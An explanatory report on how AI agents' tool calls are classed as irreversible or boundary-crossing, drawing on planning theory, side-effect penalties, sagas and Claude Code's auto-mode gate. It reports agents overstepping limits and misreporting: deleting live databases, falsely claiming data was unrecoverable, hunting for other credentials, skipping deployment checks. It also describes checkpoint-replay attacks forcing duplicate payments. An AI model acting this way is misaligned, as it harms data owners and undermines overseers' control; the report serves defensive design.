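# Classifying AI agents' actions as irreversible or boundary-crossing, and raising their risk class by the state of the target

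## Why does an agent's action need a risk class, and why is the command alone not enough?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by choosing and calling tools, with few or no human steps in between. An agent tidying a firm's customer records might search a database, edit a file, email a colleague and delete what looks like a duplicate before anyone checks its work. The search changes nothing, and the edit usually leaves an older version that can be restored, but the email and the deletion may be impossible to undo. Developers therefore sort proposed actions into levels called risk classes, which determine whether an action runs as proposed, runs in a changed form, waits for a human or does not run.

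### Agents, tool calls, targets and gates

The field has no agreed definition of an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. A tool is a function in another program that the agent can call. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools, each tool has a name and a description of the inputs it accepts, and the model picks the tool and fills in the inputs.

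Each such request is a tool call. In *Do I Need the Cloud?*, Younesi (2026) writes it as a pair, a = (z, v), where z is the tool and v is the arguments, the values the agent supplies. In a call to delete the file "draft.txt", z is the deleting tool and v is the file's name. The target is the thing the call acts on, here the file itself. The pair doesn't include the target's state, such as whether the file is the only copy or whether anyone else needs it.

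Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorted 177,436 published MCP tools into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which modify something outside the agent. Action tools rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein estimated use from downloads, so the figures measure installations more directly than agents' calls to the tools. Most action tools are for medium-stakes work such as editing files, but some send money.

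How much a change matters depends on the system it affects. A live system, also called "production", is one that real users or customers depend on. A test system is a copy or trial environment whose loss harms nobody outside the team. A staging system is a test system that closely resembles the live one so that a team can rehearse releases on it, and several people usually share it. A sandbox is an isolated environment in which the operating system limits which files and networks an agent can reach. An agent in a sandbox can still reach a live system. If a developer opens the sandbox's network so that the agent can query the live database, the sandbox still protects the developer's laptop but not the database.

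A gate is the component that receives a proposed call before it runs and allows it, refuses it or refers it to a human. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a gate by the name of auto mode. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans use it from 14 August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the path of a call through it:

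- File reads and searches run without a check, since they cannot modify anything.
- Edits inside the project folder also run, because developers can review them through version control, the software that keeps a project's earlier versions.
- Shell commands, web requests, edits elsewhere and most other calls go to a classifier, a separate model that decides whether to block them.
- After a refusal the agent receives the reason and looks for another way. Three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, stop the agent and bring in a human.

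A risk class limits human review to the few calls that warrant it, which works only if the class is right. The simpler alternatives are to ask a human about every change or about none. Claude Code used to ask by default, and users approved 93% of the requests. Anthropic reports that people who face so many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve.

### One command, four databases

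Suppose an online shop keeps its records in a database named "orders", run by the widely used database program PostgreSQL. An agent with instructions to free some disk space proposes this command:

`DROP DATABASE orders;`

PostgreSQL's `DROP DATABASE` command removes a database's catalogue entries and deletes the directory that contains its data, according to the PostgreSQL manual. The command specifies a database but not a server. The agent's existing connection determines which server receives it. Teams often use the same database name on all of their servers, so the same command can delete the database on any of them.

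| Target | What the shop loses | What would bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| A scratch copy that one engineer made this morning | A duplicate that nobody else uses | Copying it again, in minutes |
| A staging copy that the whole team shares | Test records that colleagues typed in by hand, and the afternoon's release rehearsal | A fresh copy for most of it; the colleagues must redo their own entries |
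| The live database, with a backup from 2 a.m. that the team has practised restoring | The ability to take orders until the restore finishes, and every order since 2 a.m. | The backup for the older data; payment records for some of the rest |
| The live database, with no backup | All orders and customer accounts | Fragments from emails and payment records |

The manual's entry contains a warning that the command "cannot be undone", and the warning covers all four rows equally. As a description of the command it is correct. PostgreSQL has no inverse for it, and PostgreSQL does not accept it inside a transaction block, a group of changes that a user could otherwise cancel together. As a description of what happens to the shop it is far too strong for the first row and about right for the last. What separates the two live cases is a backup, which exists somewhere else entirely and leaves no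 mark on the command. (The table specifies a tested backup because a team that has never restored from its backup does not know whether it works.)

A gate that checks only the command's text must treat all four the same. If it blocks them all, it interrupts routine cleanup of scratch copies, and users will look for a way to turn it off. If it allows them all, the shop will eventually lose its orders.

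PostgreSQL has a crude check on the target's state. The command fails if anyone else is connected to the database, which would often save a busy live system. But the check doesn't protect a live database when nobody else is connected, and it blocks an agent from deleting a scratch copy that an engineer left open in another window. An agent that gets the error can also repeat the command with the FORCE option, which tries to close the other connections first. The check also doesn't show whether a backup exists.

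A command's wording can mislead about the operation as well as the target. In *Can You Undo It?*, a proposal for classifying tool calls by how far people can reverse them, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) point out that a database query beginning with SELECT, the usual word for reading data, can call functions that do more than read data. Anthropic instructs its classifier to judge an action by its real-world impact, not the wording of the call. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to assess the contents of the script. This helps with disguised commands, but "DROP DATABASE orders" is already explicit, and a classifier that understands it perfectly still can't tell from the command alone which of four possible outcomes will follow.

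Anthropic lists honest mistakes as one of four causes of dangerous actions. In these, the agent treats a shared resource as a test resource, or somebody else's branch (a separate line of work on the code) as its own. The company's internal incident log includes attempts to run migrations (changes to a database's structure) against a production database. At the software company PocketOS, an agent deleted live data.

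The missing facts also make it harder to measure how common such actions are. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API and had Claude classify them. About 8,000 calls (0.8%) appeared irreversible, and 80% of the sample came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a human approval step. But the classification could not distinguish actions in production from actions in evaluations. Some of the calls classed as irreversible may have affected no real system, and some that looked routine may have changed a live system with no backup. The 0.8% figure is therefore reasonable evidence that irreversible actions are a small minority of what agents do, but weak evidence of their exact share.

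### Four questions that are easy to run together

People who call an action "dangerous" may mean any of several things, and the answers can differ for the same call:

- Can anyone undo the effect?
- Did the user, or whoever owns the target, allow it?
- How much harm would it do?
- How sure is the agent that the call is right?

Waghmare and Sufi separate the first question from the other three. In their account, permission to call a tool does not mean that anyone can undo a mistake made with it, and an action that a later step can remedy may still do serious harm in the meantime.

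A bank's agent might freeze a customer's card by mistake and unfreeze it an hour later. The account is fully restored, but the customer has missed a flight. If the agent freezes fifty thousand cards, the action is just as reversible, but the harm is enormous. A gate that checked only for reversibility would allow the mass freeze.

Whether an agent has permission to act is also separate from whether the action can be undone. Suppose a sales manager tells an agent to email a price to a customer, and the price is missing a zero. The agent had permission to send the email, but as Vanlightly notes in *Remediation*, an essay on recovering from agents' errors, the recipient cannot unread it. Anthropic's incident log contains the opposite case. An agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Reading the files changed nothing, so there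 was nothing to undo, but auto mode blocks this action because the tokens might belong to a different task.

The agent's own certainty is a poor guide to the other three answers. Vanlightly recounts two cases from users' reports. In the first, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted the production database of a user, Jason Lemkin, during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible and the data was permanently lost, but he tried a rollback anyway and recovered the data. In the second, Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, tried to create a folder and failed. It then moved the user's files one by one as though the folder existed, which destroyed them, and reported that this stage of the work was complete. Both agents confidently misreported the state of their targets, so a gate needs some source for that state other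 than the agent's account.

Confidence is still useful. Younesi tested a gate in which a small model proposes each step and a larger one takes over the doubtful ones. The gate estimates the probability that a proposed call is wrong, partly from how consistently the small model produces the same call when asked again. It then adjusts the threshold according to the call's consequences, such as whether the tool only reads or also changes something. The small model therefore needs more confidence to carry out a destructive call than a harmless one. On 52 test tasks, the small model made 8 wrong calls of the riskier kinds alone and 2 with the gate. The test was small and used one family of models, so I would not rely much on the numbers. The design is still sensible, because a high-confidence deletion and a low-confidence search need different treatment, and a single score combining confidence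 and consequences could rank them the same.

### The Partnership on AI's three factors

One published way to decide where checks are needed comes from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit body that brings together companies, universities and civil-society groups. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, from September 2025, concerns automated monitoring that follows an agent as it works and either halts it or calls a human when something looks wrong. Such monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and poorly calibrated monitoring may swamp the people who have to respond to it. The report's contributors, who include staff of OpenAI, Microsoft and GitHub, therefore give three factors that determine how robust it should be:

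- **Stakes** are how serious the consequences of a failure could be. They are high where an agent can access sensitive financial data or alter critical code, and low where it schedules meetings or summarises text.
- **Reversibility** is how easily someone can correct a failure afterwards. The irreversible examples are financial transactions, deleting or overwriting data, and sending communications. Work in a sandbox or test environment counts as reversible.
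- **Affordances** are what the agent's design enables it to do. An agent that chooses and chains tools freely and keeps its memory between sessions needs closer watching than one with a fixed workflow.

Deleting data is on the irreversible list and working in a test environment is on the reversible one, so dropping the scratch copy fits both. The sensible reading is that the target decides which list applies, which means the type of action alone cannot classify the call. The examples also do not distinguish a live database with a backup from one without. Affordances are the same for all four databases because the agent is the same. That factor helps a developer decide how much monitoring an agent needs overall, but it cannot rank one of the agent's calls against another. Permission is not one of the three factors, so stopping the search for access tokens would require another rule.

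*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a scheme for banks and insurers, ranks twelve classes of action by reversibility and consequence. Moving funds is irreversible. Altering permissions or deploying to production is irreversible and also amplifies risk. On this ranking alone, an agent that reads documents unsupervised is a lower risk than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for a human to approve with one click, although a separate adjustment for the agent's authority over data can raise the reading agent's risk considerably. At least one class depends on the target as well as the command. "Deploy to production" names the target, so a gate that receives only the word "deploy" cannot determine whether the class applies.

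## When is an action irreversible?

In everyday terms, an action is irreversible if nobody can undo it. This definition doesn't specify what counts as undoing or who must be able to do it. Planning researchers ask whether further actions can restore the earlier state, reinforcement learning researchers measure how many options an action closes off, and database researchers ask whether a later step can compensate for the damage. Recent classifications of AI agents' tool calls borrow from this older work, mostly from planning and databases.

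### Getting the earlier state back

Automated planning is the branch of AI that finds sequences of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. A state is a complete list of the facts that hold in the modelled world. An action has preconditions, which must hold before it can run, and effects, which change some of the facts. Planning researchers such as Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021) call an action reversible if some sequence of actions restores the state that held before it. They study reversibility partly to avoid dead ends, which are states from which no plan reaches the goal. A reversible action can't lead into a dead end, because the earlier state can always be restored.

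In the full definition, given in *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2026), an action a is reversible over a set of states S if, for every state s in S where a can run, some sequence of actions leads from the result of a back to s. The sequence may differ from one starting state to the next. If the same sequence works for every state in S, the action is uniformly reversible, and the sequence is its reverse plan.

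The non-uniform version depends on someone remembering the earlier state. Suppose an agent sets the price of a product to £12. Setting the price back to its old value, whether that was £10 or £15, undoes the call. Every starting state can be restored this way, so the action is reversible. But the result is the same whatever the old price was, so a person who sees only the new price can't tell which price to restore. Somebody has to record the old price before the call runs. Saving the target's state before a call so that it can be restored afterwards is called prior-state capture.

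Morak and colleagues restate an earlier result that a single reverse plan works in every possible state only if the action and all the plan's steps involve only facts that the action's preconditions already fix. A tool that creates a file only if no file of that name exists meets this condition. The file was absent before, so deleting it always restores the earlier state. A tool that creates the file or silently overwrites an existing one does not meet the condition, even though both tools might be called "write file" and leave the same file behind.

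The same researchers extend the definitions from single actions to action schemas, which are templates such as "load package p into truck t". A schema is to an action roughly what a tool is to a tool call. Some schemas are easy to classify, since unloading reverses loading for any package and truck. In general, though, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every schema and every logical condition on the state whether the schema is reversible. An algorithm does exist when the set of objects is fixed and finite, but the memory it needs can grow exponentially. Even a developer with a perfect formal model of every tool could not count on computing the answer before each call.

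Undoing an action can also go wrong. *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions* (Med, Chrpa et al., 2024) gives the example of airing a room by opening a window and a door. Closing the window in the draught may break it. Airing the room is therefore weakly reversible, because there is a chance of getting the earlier state back. It is strongly reversible only if some procedure guarantees the return. Such a procedure exists if the door was originally closed and closing it first stops the draught, so that the window is safe to close. An action that can be undone only from a backup the team has never tried to restore is weakly reversible at best.

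All of these definitions compare lists of facts. If the model of a price change has no fact for "a customer saw the wrong price", the change counts as reversible, whatever the customer did next. The definitions also leave out the time and resources needed to undo an action.

### Measuring what an action closes off

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, so researchers who want it to avoid damage need an amount to subtract from its reward. A yes-or-no definition of irreversibility is of limited use for this. One simple penalty depends on whether the agent can still return to an earlier state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that this penalty reaches its maximum at the first irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for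 breaking another ninety-nine.

Their alternative, relative reachability, compares the current state with a baseline, such as the state that would hold if the agent had done nothing. Write R(x; y) for how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. In the simplest version, where actions have certain outcomes, R is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it can't. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states s:

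d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

Here |S| is the number of states. Taking the maximum with zero discards any gains, so an agent cannot offset the options it closes by opening others.

Suppose a world has one file with three possible states: in its folder, in the bin, or gone. The agent can move the file between the folder and the bin, and can permanently delete it from either. In the baseline state, the file is in its folder.

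| Where the file is now | Can reach "folder" | Can reach "bin" | Can reach "gone" | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folder | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gone | 0 | 0 | 1 | (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.67 |

Krakovna and colleagues also use a version that multiplies reachability by a discount for every step the agent needs. With a discount of 0.9, binning the file lowers the reachability of the folder from 1 to 0.9 and raises that of the bin from 0.9 to 1. Only the loss counts, so the penalty is 0.1/3, or about 0.03. The penalty for permanent deletion is (1 + 0.9)/3, or about 0.63.

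The choice of baseline mattered as much as the formula. In one of the small grid worlds where the researchers trained agents, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry human. With the starting state as the baseline, relative reachability led the agent to take the dish off the belt, because the human eating the sushi would irreversibly change that state. In another, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, the discounted penalty led it to rescue the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt to be smashed. Comparing each state with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action avoided both problems.

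The sushi problem also arises on shared systems, where an agent whose baseline is the state it started from will count a colleague's work since then as damage.

Relative reachability gives a clear meaning to "more irreversible", but a gate could hardly calculate it. The exact formula needs the reachability between every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues say is not tractable beyond grid worlds. The formula also counts all states equally, so permanent deletion in the example above scores 0.67 whether the file is a shopping list or a firm's only customer list. The researchers suggest weighting the states by how much people value them, which again requires human judgement.

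Other researchers let the agent learn what it can undo. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that learns one policy for doing the task and another for resetting the environment afterwards. Before each step, the agent estimates how well the reset policy could recover from it. If the estimate is below a threshold, the agent skips the step and starts resetting. In a small grid world, a stricter threshold cut manual resets by 78% without adding to the steps needed to solve the task. In a simulated pushing task, the agent eventually earned the same reward as a conventionally trained agent, with half as many manual resets.

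The method treats a state as irreversible once the reset policy has failed N times in a row. But repeated failure may only mean that the agent hasn't yet learned how to return from that state, and the set of states that count as safe grows as its skill improves.

Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, infer irreversibility from the order of events. According to *When to Ask for Help* (2022), their classifier predicts whether a change from one state to another is more likely than the reverse change. Broken vases never become intact again, so the classifier should learn that breaking is irreversible. *Learning to Undo* (2025) objects that the method's fixed time window misses returns that take many steps, and that one threshold for a whole environment is too coarse. A more basic difficulty for agents on live systems is that both methods need experience of irreversible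 changes, which is harmless to gather in a simulator but could do serious damage in a customer database.

### Making good what nobody can restore

A database transaction takes effect as a whole or not at all. To guarantee this, the database may block other users from the affected data until the transaction ends. Blocking them is tolerable for a fraction of a second, but unworkable for a process that lasts hours or involves several firms.

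Garcia-Molina and Salem's *Sagas* (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into steps T1 to Tn, each of which takes effect immediately, and pairing steps with compensating steps. If the process fails after step Tj, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order, from Cj back to C1. Suppose an agent books a flight, then a hotel, and then fails to book a car the customer needs. It cancels the hotel and then the flight. This doesn't restore the earlier state, because the customer may lose a cancellation fee and both firms still have a record of the booking, but it leaves the customer in an acceptable position. Such an action is compensable, meaning that it can't be undone exactly but a further action can make up for its effects at a stated cost.

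Compensation can be better than restoration when others are changing the same data. Suppose a flight has 40 bookings and the agent adds one, making 41. Before the agent cancels, someone else books a seat, making 42. A compensating step subtracts one, which correctly leaves 41. Restoring the count from before the agent's booking would give 40 and omit the other person's booking.

Developers have since applied the pattern to language-model agents. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, SagaLLM, which generates compensating actions while it constructs a workflow and runs them in reverse order if the workflow fails. A language model writes this recovery logic, and if it is wrong about what undoes a step, nobody may notice until someone needs to undo that step.

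### Classes for agents' tool calls

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions into four classes:

- **Idempotent** actions leave the outside world unchanged, such as reading a file or querying a database.
- **Reversible** actions have an exact inverse. Deleting a new file reverses its creation.
- **Compensable** actions have no exact inverse, but a further action leads to an acceptable state. The examples are cancelling a ticket for a fee and sending a correction after an email.
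- **Irreversible** actions have no compensation, or only one at a prohibitive cost. The examples are a settled payment and the deletion of unique data without a backup.

The name of the "idempotent" class is confusing. An operation is normally idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a price to £12 is idempotent in that sense, even though it changes the price.

Zhai and colleagues designed the classes for users who change their minds while an agent is working. If an earlier action conflicts with the new instructions, a read needs no undoing, and a reversible action takes one inverse step to undo. Compensating for a compensable action involves some unavoidable overhead. After an irreversible action, the agent can't fully satisfy the new instructions. They state this as a proposition, but it follows directly from the definitions, so it mainly spells out what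 the classes mean.

In their experiments, an agent went back only as far as the earliest costly action that conflicted with the new instructions. Over 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, the quality of its results was statistically indistinguishable from that of starting again, which wasted 14.6 times as many completed steps. The researchers had labelled the simulated tools with their classes beforehand, so the experiments support the claim that the classes are useful once known, but don't test whether anyone can assign them correctly.

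Waghmare and Sufi use five levels. The examples below come from a registry they maintain, which assigns levels to published tools. Git is a version-control program, and SQLite is a database program that stores its data in one file.

| Level | What recovery takes | Example from the registry |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since the call changes no outside state | Showing the changes that Git will include in the next commit |
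| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state that no outsider has seen changed | Making a Git commit, which saves a version of the project |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a bounded and knowable cost, that reaches an equivalent state the responsible party accepts | Creating a table in SQLite |
| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unbounded effort; also covers changes to access, credentials, availability and physical things | Removing files from the set that Git will include in the next commit |
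| R4, irreversible | No recall or compensation is possible, as with disclosure or unrecoverable destruction | Running a writing query in SQLite |

The classifier assigns each call the level of its worst effect, assuming the call succeeds as requested. It assigns R4 to any call it doesn't recognise.

Exact restoration has three requirements. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The principal, the party on whose authority the agent acts, must already be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. And outsiders must not have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log with every old value in it meets the first requirement but doesn't enable anyone to write those values back. In the £12 price example, the third requirement fails on its own if a customer orders before the agent resets the price. The agent may have saved the old price and have permission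 to restore it, but doing so doesn't cancel the order.

The record supplies the information that non-uniform reversal needs, and the authority requirement limits reversal to actions that a particular party can take. The requirement about outsiders is the main addition to the planning definition, because planning models usually contain no observers.

The two classifications differ on email. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put intended delivery of content to outsiders at R4, even where the sender can delete the stored message. A correction repairs a wrong meeting time but does nothing for a leaked medical record. R4 is the safer choice for a gate that can't evaluate a message's content, but it puts both cases at the same level, so a separate measure of severity is needed to distinguish them.

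Waghmare and Sufi do not apply the rule to incidental notifications, such as the automatic email that goes out when someone edits a shared task. They classify the edit by whether it is recoverable. This convention is hard to apply consistently. Sufi later reviewed a sample of the registry with AI suggestions. The sample included all 31 tools with the draft level R1, and Sufi approved only one of them at that level. The other thirty received higher levels, partly because of different assumptions about who might observe a change and who could reverse it. The review is weak evidence about the tools because it relied on one reviewer who approved most ratings in batches, but the gap suggests that the "restorable" label is harder to justify than it seems.

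### Trying the undo

A label such as "restorable" is a prediction, and Waghmare and Sufi tested several of these predictions on small artificial files and databases.

For files, an agent's edit went into a text file, and the researchers then tried three ways of removing it. One put back the whole saved copy. Another did so only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The last was a three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, and tries to remove only the agent's change. Four versions of the file, four scenarios and three methods made 48 observations. All four versions of the file gave the same result in every case:

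| What happened after the agent's edit | Put back the saved copy | Put back only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| A colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague's work erased | Left alone for a human | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work kept |
| A colleague edited the same line | Colleague's work erased | Left alone for a human | Left alone for a human |

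In the remaining scenario no saved copy was available. The call fell back to R4, and the edit never ran.

Suppose the agent garbles the opening paragraph of a contract at 10:00, and a colleague corrects the payment terms at 10:20. At 10:30 someone notices the garbled opening and restores the copy from 9:59. The file now matches its earlier state, which satisfies the planning definition, but the colleague's correction is lost. The restoration should have produced the file as it would have been if the agent had never touched it, including that correction. Krakovna and colleagues reached much the same conclusion in their sushi example.

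The Git and SQLite experiments covered six tools in 16 scenarios, each with two sample texts. Repeating all 32 observations gave identical results. Undoing an ordinary commit with a "soft reset", the documented method, restored everything the researchers measured. The soft reset failed when the commit had completed a merge. While a merge is in progress, Git keeps small marker files that identify the branch being merged. Committing removes these markers. The soft reset restored the files and the branch's position but not the markers, so Git no longer had a merge in progress. If the user then commits again without noticing, Git records an ordinary change with no link to the merged branch. The registry rates every commit R1, which is therefore too lenient when commits are undone this way.

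In SQLite, deleting a newly created table normally restored the database's earlier structure and rows. But if the table used AUTOINCREMENT, which numbers rows automatically and never reuses a number, deleting it left behind `sqlite_sequence`, an internal table that SQLite creates to track the numbering. The leftover table was empty and probably harmless, and this sort of difference separates R2 from R1.

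Undoing the agent's action could also remove work that other people had done since. When a colleague had added a row to the new table, deleting the table erased the row, and the database looked exactly as it had at the start. When a contributor had committed after the agent, undoing "the last commit" removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. In both cases, a simple check for later changes stopped the undo and saved the other person's work.

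The registry rates the tool for writing queries R4, the highest level, because SQLite makes each update permanent before the tool returns, so a rollback command has nothing to cancel. But the researchers could reverse an update when they had saved the old values beforehand. Their reversing query changed the row only if it still contained the agent's value. It worked when nobody else had changed anything and when a colleague had changed a different row. When a colleague had changed the same row, it left the newer value in place.

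To test browsers, the researchers closed tabs that contained half-written drafts. They ran 46 cases each in Chromium and Firefox and 20 in Safari, then repeated them all. Reopening the closed tab brought back text from an unsaved plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. A draft in an unsaved rich-text editor, the kind with formatting buttons, did not come back in any of the three. Restarting Chromium or Firefox also lost the plain text, unless the page had been saving each change to the browser's local storage. The results show that "close tab" has no single level, but they can't be used to rank the browsers, which also differed in version and in how the researchers controlled them.

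Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims, so the counts don't measure how often recovery fails in practice. Two sample texts in one scenario also aren't two independent tests. Still, the Git merge failure is enough to refute an unconditional promise of recovery. The experiments ran one change after another, so they don't show how the checks perform when a colleague saves during the restoration.

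### Who must undo it, by when, and from what

Suppose an agent deletes a folder from a firm's shared drive. The drive keeps deleted folders for 30 days in a bin that only administrators can open, and the firm keeps monthly backups for a year. The agent cannot reverse the deletion, but an administrator can for 30 days. After that, the administrator can recover only the version in the last monthly backup, without any work done since, and after a year the folder cannot be recovered at all. If the folder contains a tender due at five o'clock today and the administrator is unavailable until after the deadline, the folder cannot be restored in time to submit the tender.

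The same deletion can therefore have several correct classifications. It is R3 for the agent, which has to ask a human, but may be R1 for the administrator during the first month. A level means little without stating who would do the restoring, how much time is available and which copies exist. The Replit agent that wrongly ruled out a rollback had misjudged these facts.

Under a definition that takes this into account, an action is irreversible if those responsible can neither undo its effects nor acceptably compensate for them with the means they have. "Those responsible" could mean the agent alone or the whole organisation, and the better choice depends on the decision. If an agent is working overnight with nobody on call, only what the agent itself can restore will help before morning. For a manager deciding whether agents may ever delete folders, the administrator's bin and the backups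 also count.

The means of reversing an action can also change while the agent works. Deleting old backups to free disk space may disturb nobody, because nobody was using them, but it makes each later deletion on the live system harder to reverse. A list of risk levels can therefore become wrong during a task even if the agent's tools stay the same.

Disclosure is irreversible even with more time, wider authority or better backups, because none of these can make a recipient forget a message. Waghmare and Sufi let an organisation lower a tool's level if it documents a reason, such as a reliable way of saving the earlier state, but they don't allow this for disclosures. Changing a leaked password compensates for the leak by limiting further harm, but an outsider still knows anything they read with the old password.

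### Restoring an agent without restoring the world

Many agent frameworks, the software developers use to build agents, save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's working state, such as its conversation so far and its place in the task. If the agent crashes or makes a mistake, the operator can return it to an earlier checkpoint. Zhai and colleagues distinguish the agent's information from the state of the outside world, and only the information can always be rolled back.

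Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, examine what happens when the two come apart. In their example, a user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob:

1. The agent generates a unique reference number, and the bank makes the transfer.
2. The agent contacts a receipt service that Bob controls. The service returns a malformed reply, and the agent crashes.
3. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent now has no record of having paid.
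4. The agent tries again with a new reference number. The bank finds no match, treats the request as a new payment and sends another $500.

Banks use reference numbers to catch accidental repeats, and this works if the caller repeats the same request. A conventional program can do that, but a language model writes its request anew each time. Zheng and colleagues note that rounding differences in the hardware can change the model's output even at the setting meant to make it most repeatable. Bob can exploit this variation by crashing the agent again after each payment.

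The researchers tested the attack with Claude Code running the open model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. The agent made a duplicate payment in all ten trials with a restored checkpoint and in none of the ten without one. These trials show that restoring a checkpoint can cause a duplicate payment, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens, because they used one set-up designed to expose the flaw. A framework that generated the reference number itself and saved it before the call should prevent this version of the attack.

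A related attack reuses an approval. A manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent receives a single-use token. After the deletion, a dishonest employee restores the agent to its state just after the approval and tells it to delete another customer's data with the same token. If the server checks only that the token is genuine, it deletes the second customer's data too, as happened in both of the researchers' attempts. When the server kept a list of used tokens, it refused every reuse.

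Zheng and colleagues also found reports of related problems in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed, including tools that ran again when LangGraph resumed a task and emails that CrewAI sent twice. Some of the reports describe calls that ran twice but do not mention a restored checkpoint, so the survey is better evidence of careless repetition in general than of this flaw. Google warns in the documentation for its framework that rewinding an agent does not undo its outside effects.

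Their proposed remedy, ACRFence, would keep a log of irreversible calls outside the agent. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new call with the log. If the call had the same meaning as an earlier one, ACRFence would return the earlier response without running the new call. If the recipient or another important detail had changed, it would block the call until someone explicitly started a new branch of the task. It would also warn the agent before the agent reused a token that had already been used. The researchers have not yet built or tested ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the model could misjudge a call or be misled by one designed to deceive it. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) goes further by formally specifying how a framework should behave when it resumes a task, testing five frameworks against that specification, and providing a repair for the component that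 saves checkpoints. Such remedies can prevent a second payment to Bob, but if the first was also a mistake, the user still has to persuade Bob or the bank to return it.

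## What counts as crossing a boundary?

An action crosses a boundary when it exceeds a limit that comes from the sandbox, ownership, trust or what the user authorised. The second payment to Bob was hard to reverse, and it also crossed a boundary because the user had asked for only one payment. Even if Bob had returned the extra $500 within a minute, the agent would still have spent money that nobody told it to spend.

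Present systems draw such limits in at least six places:

| Boundary | What lies beyond it | An action that crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Files and networks that the operating system keeps out of the agent's reach | Saving a file outside the project folder |
| Ownership | Things the agent did not create | Cancelling a colleague's job on a shared computer cluster |
| Trust | Domains and services outside the environment that the user has declared | Running code from a stranger's repository |
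| Authorisation | Anything the user did not ask for | Deploying a fix when the user asked only for a diagnosis |
| Disclosure | People who could not see the information before | Posting a confidential script on a public page |
| Safeguards | Logging, review and the agent's own permissions | Skipping a check that should precede a release |

A program can check some of these much more easily than others. The operating system can determine whether a file is outside the project folder, and a list of approved domains is enough for a simple trust check. Ownership is harder to check because it requires a record of who created what, which many shared systems keep badly. Authorisation is also harder because it depends on what a person meant by an instruction.

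In practice, an action can also cross one boundary without crossing another. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computer cluster. A trust boundary around the whole company would not have stopped this, because the destination was inside it, but the token still ended up on a machine where it should not have been.

### Claude Code: trust in one repository

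The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode uses a description of the user's environment, which lists the domains, cloud storage, code-hosting accounts and internal services that count as inside the boundary. By default, only the repository (a project's files and their saved history) in which the user is working counts as inside. The company's other repositories and servers count as external until the user adds them, so a firm with many internal services can expect false alarms. The opposite default would be more dangerous, because the classifier would treat an unfamiliar server as a safe place to send data.

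Anthropic supplies more than twenty block rules in four groups. It lists five cases from its incident log separately, but they fit under three of the groups:

| Group of rules | What the rules block | Cases from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy or exfiltrate | Irreversible loss, such as mass deletion of cloud storage, and sending internal data outside | A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". It listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a delete command. Another agent tried to share a script for debugging through GitHub Gist, a site for posting pieces of code. |
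| Degrade security posture | Making a system harder to monitor or defend, for example by disabling logs or changing the agent's own permissions | None of the five |
| Cross trust boundaries | Acting on things the agent has no basis to trust, such as code from outside repositories, and scanning for usable credentials | After a login error, an agent searched for other access tokens. |
| Bypass review or affect others | Skipping safeguards on shared systems, and changing jobs or resources the agent did not create | A user told an agent to "cancel my job". It picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Another agent's deployment failed a preliminary check, so it tried again with an option that skips the check. |

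Only the first group mentions irreversible loss. The rules in the other groups apply even when the action is easy to undo, such as when an agent turns off a log that an administrator can turn back on.

Some harmless actions match a block rule, so Anthropic also supplies a short list of exceptions. An agent may install software packages that the project already declares, follow standard login procedures, and upload its changes to the branch it is working on. The classifier checks the block rules first, then the exceptions, and then whether the user's words authorise the action.

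### Codex: the request to leave the sandbox

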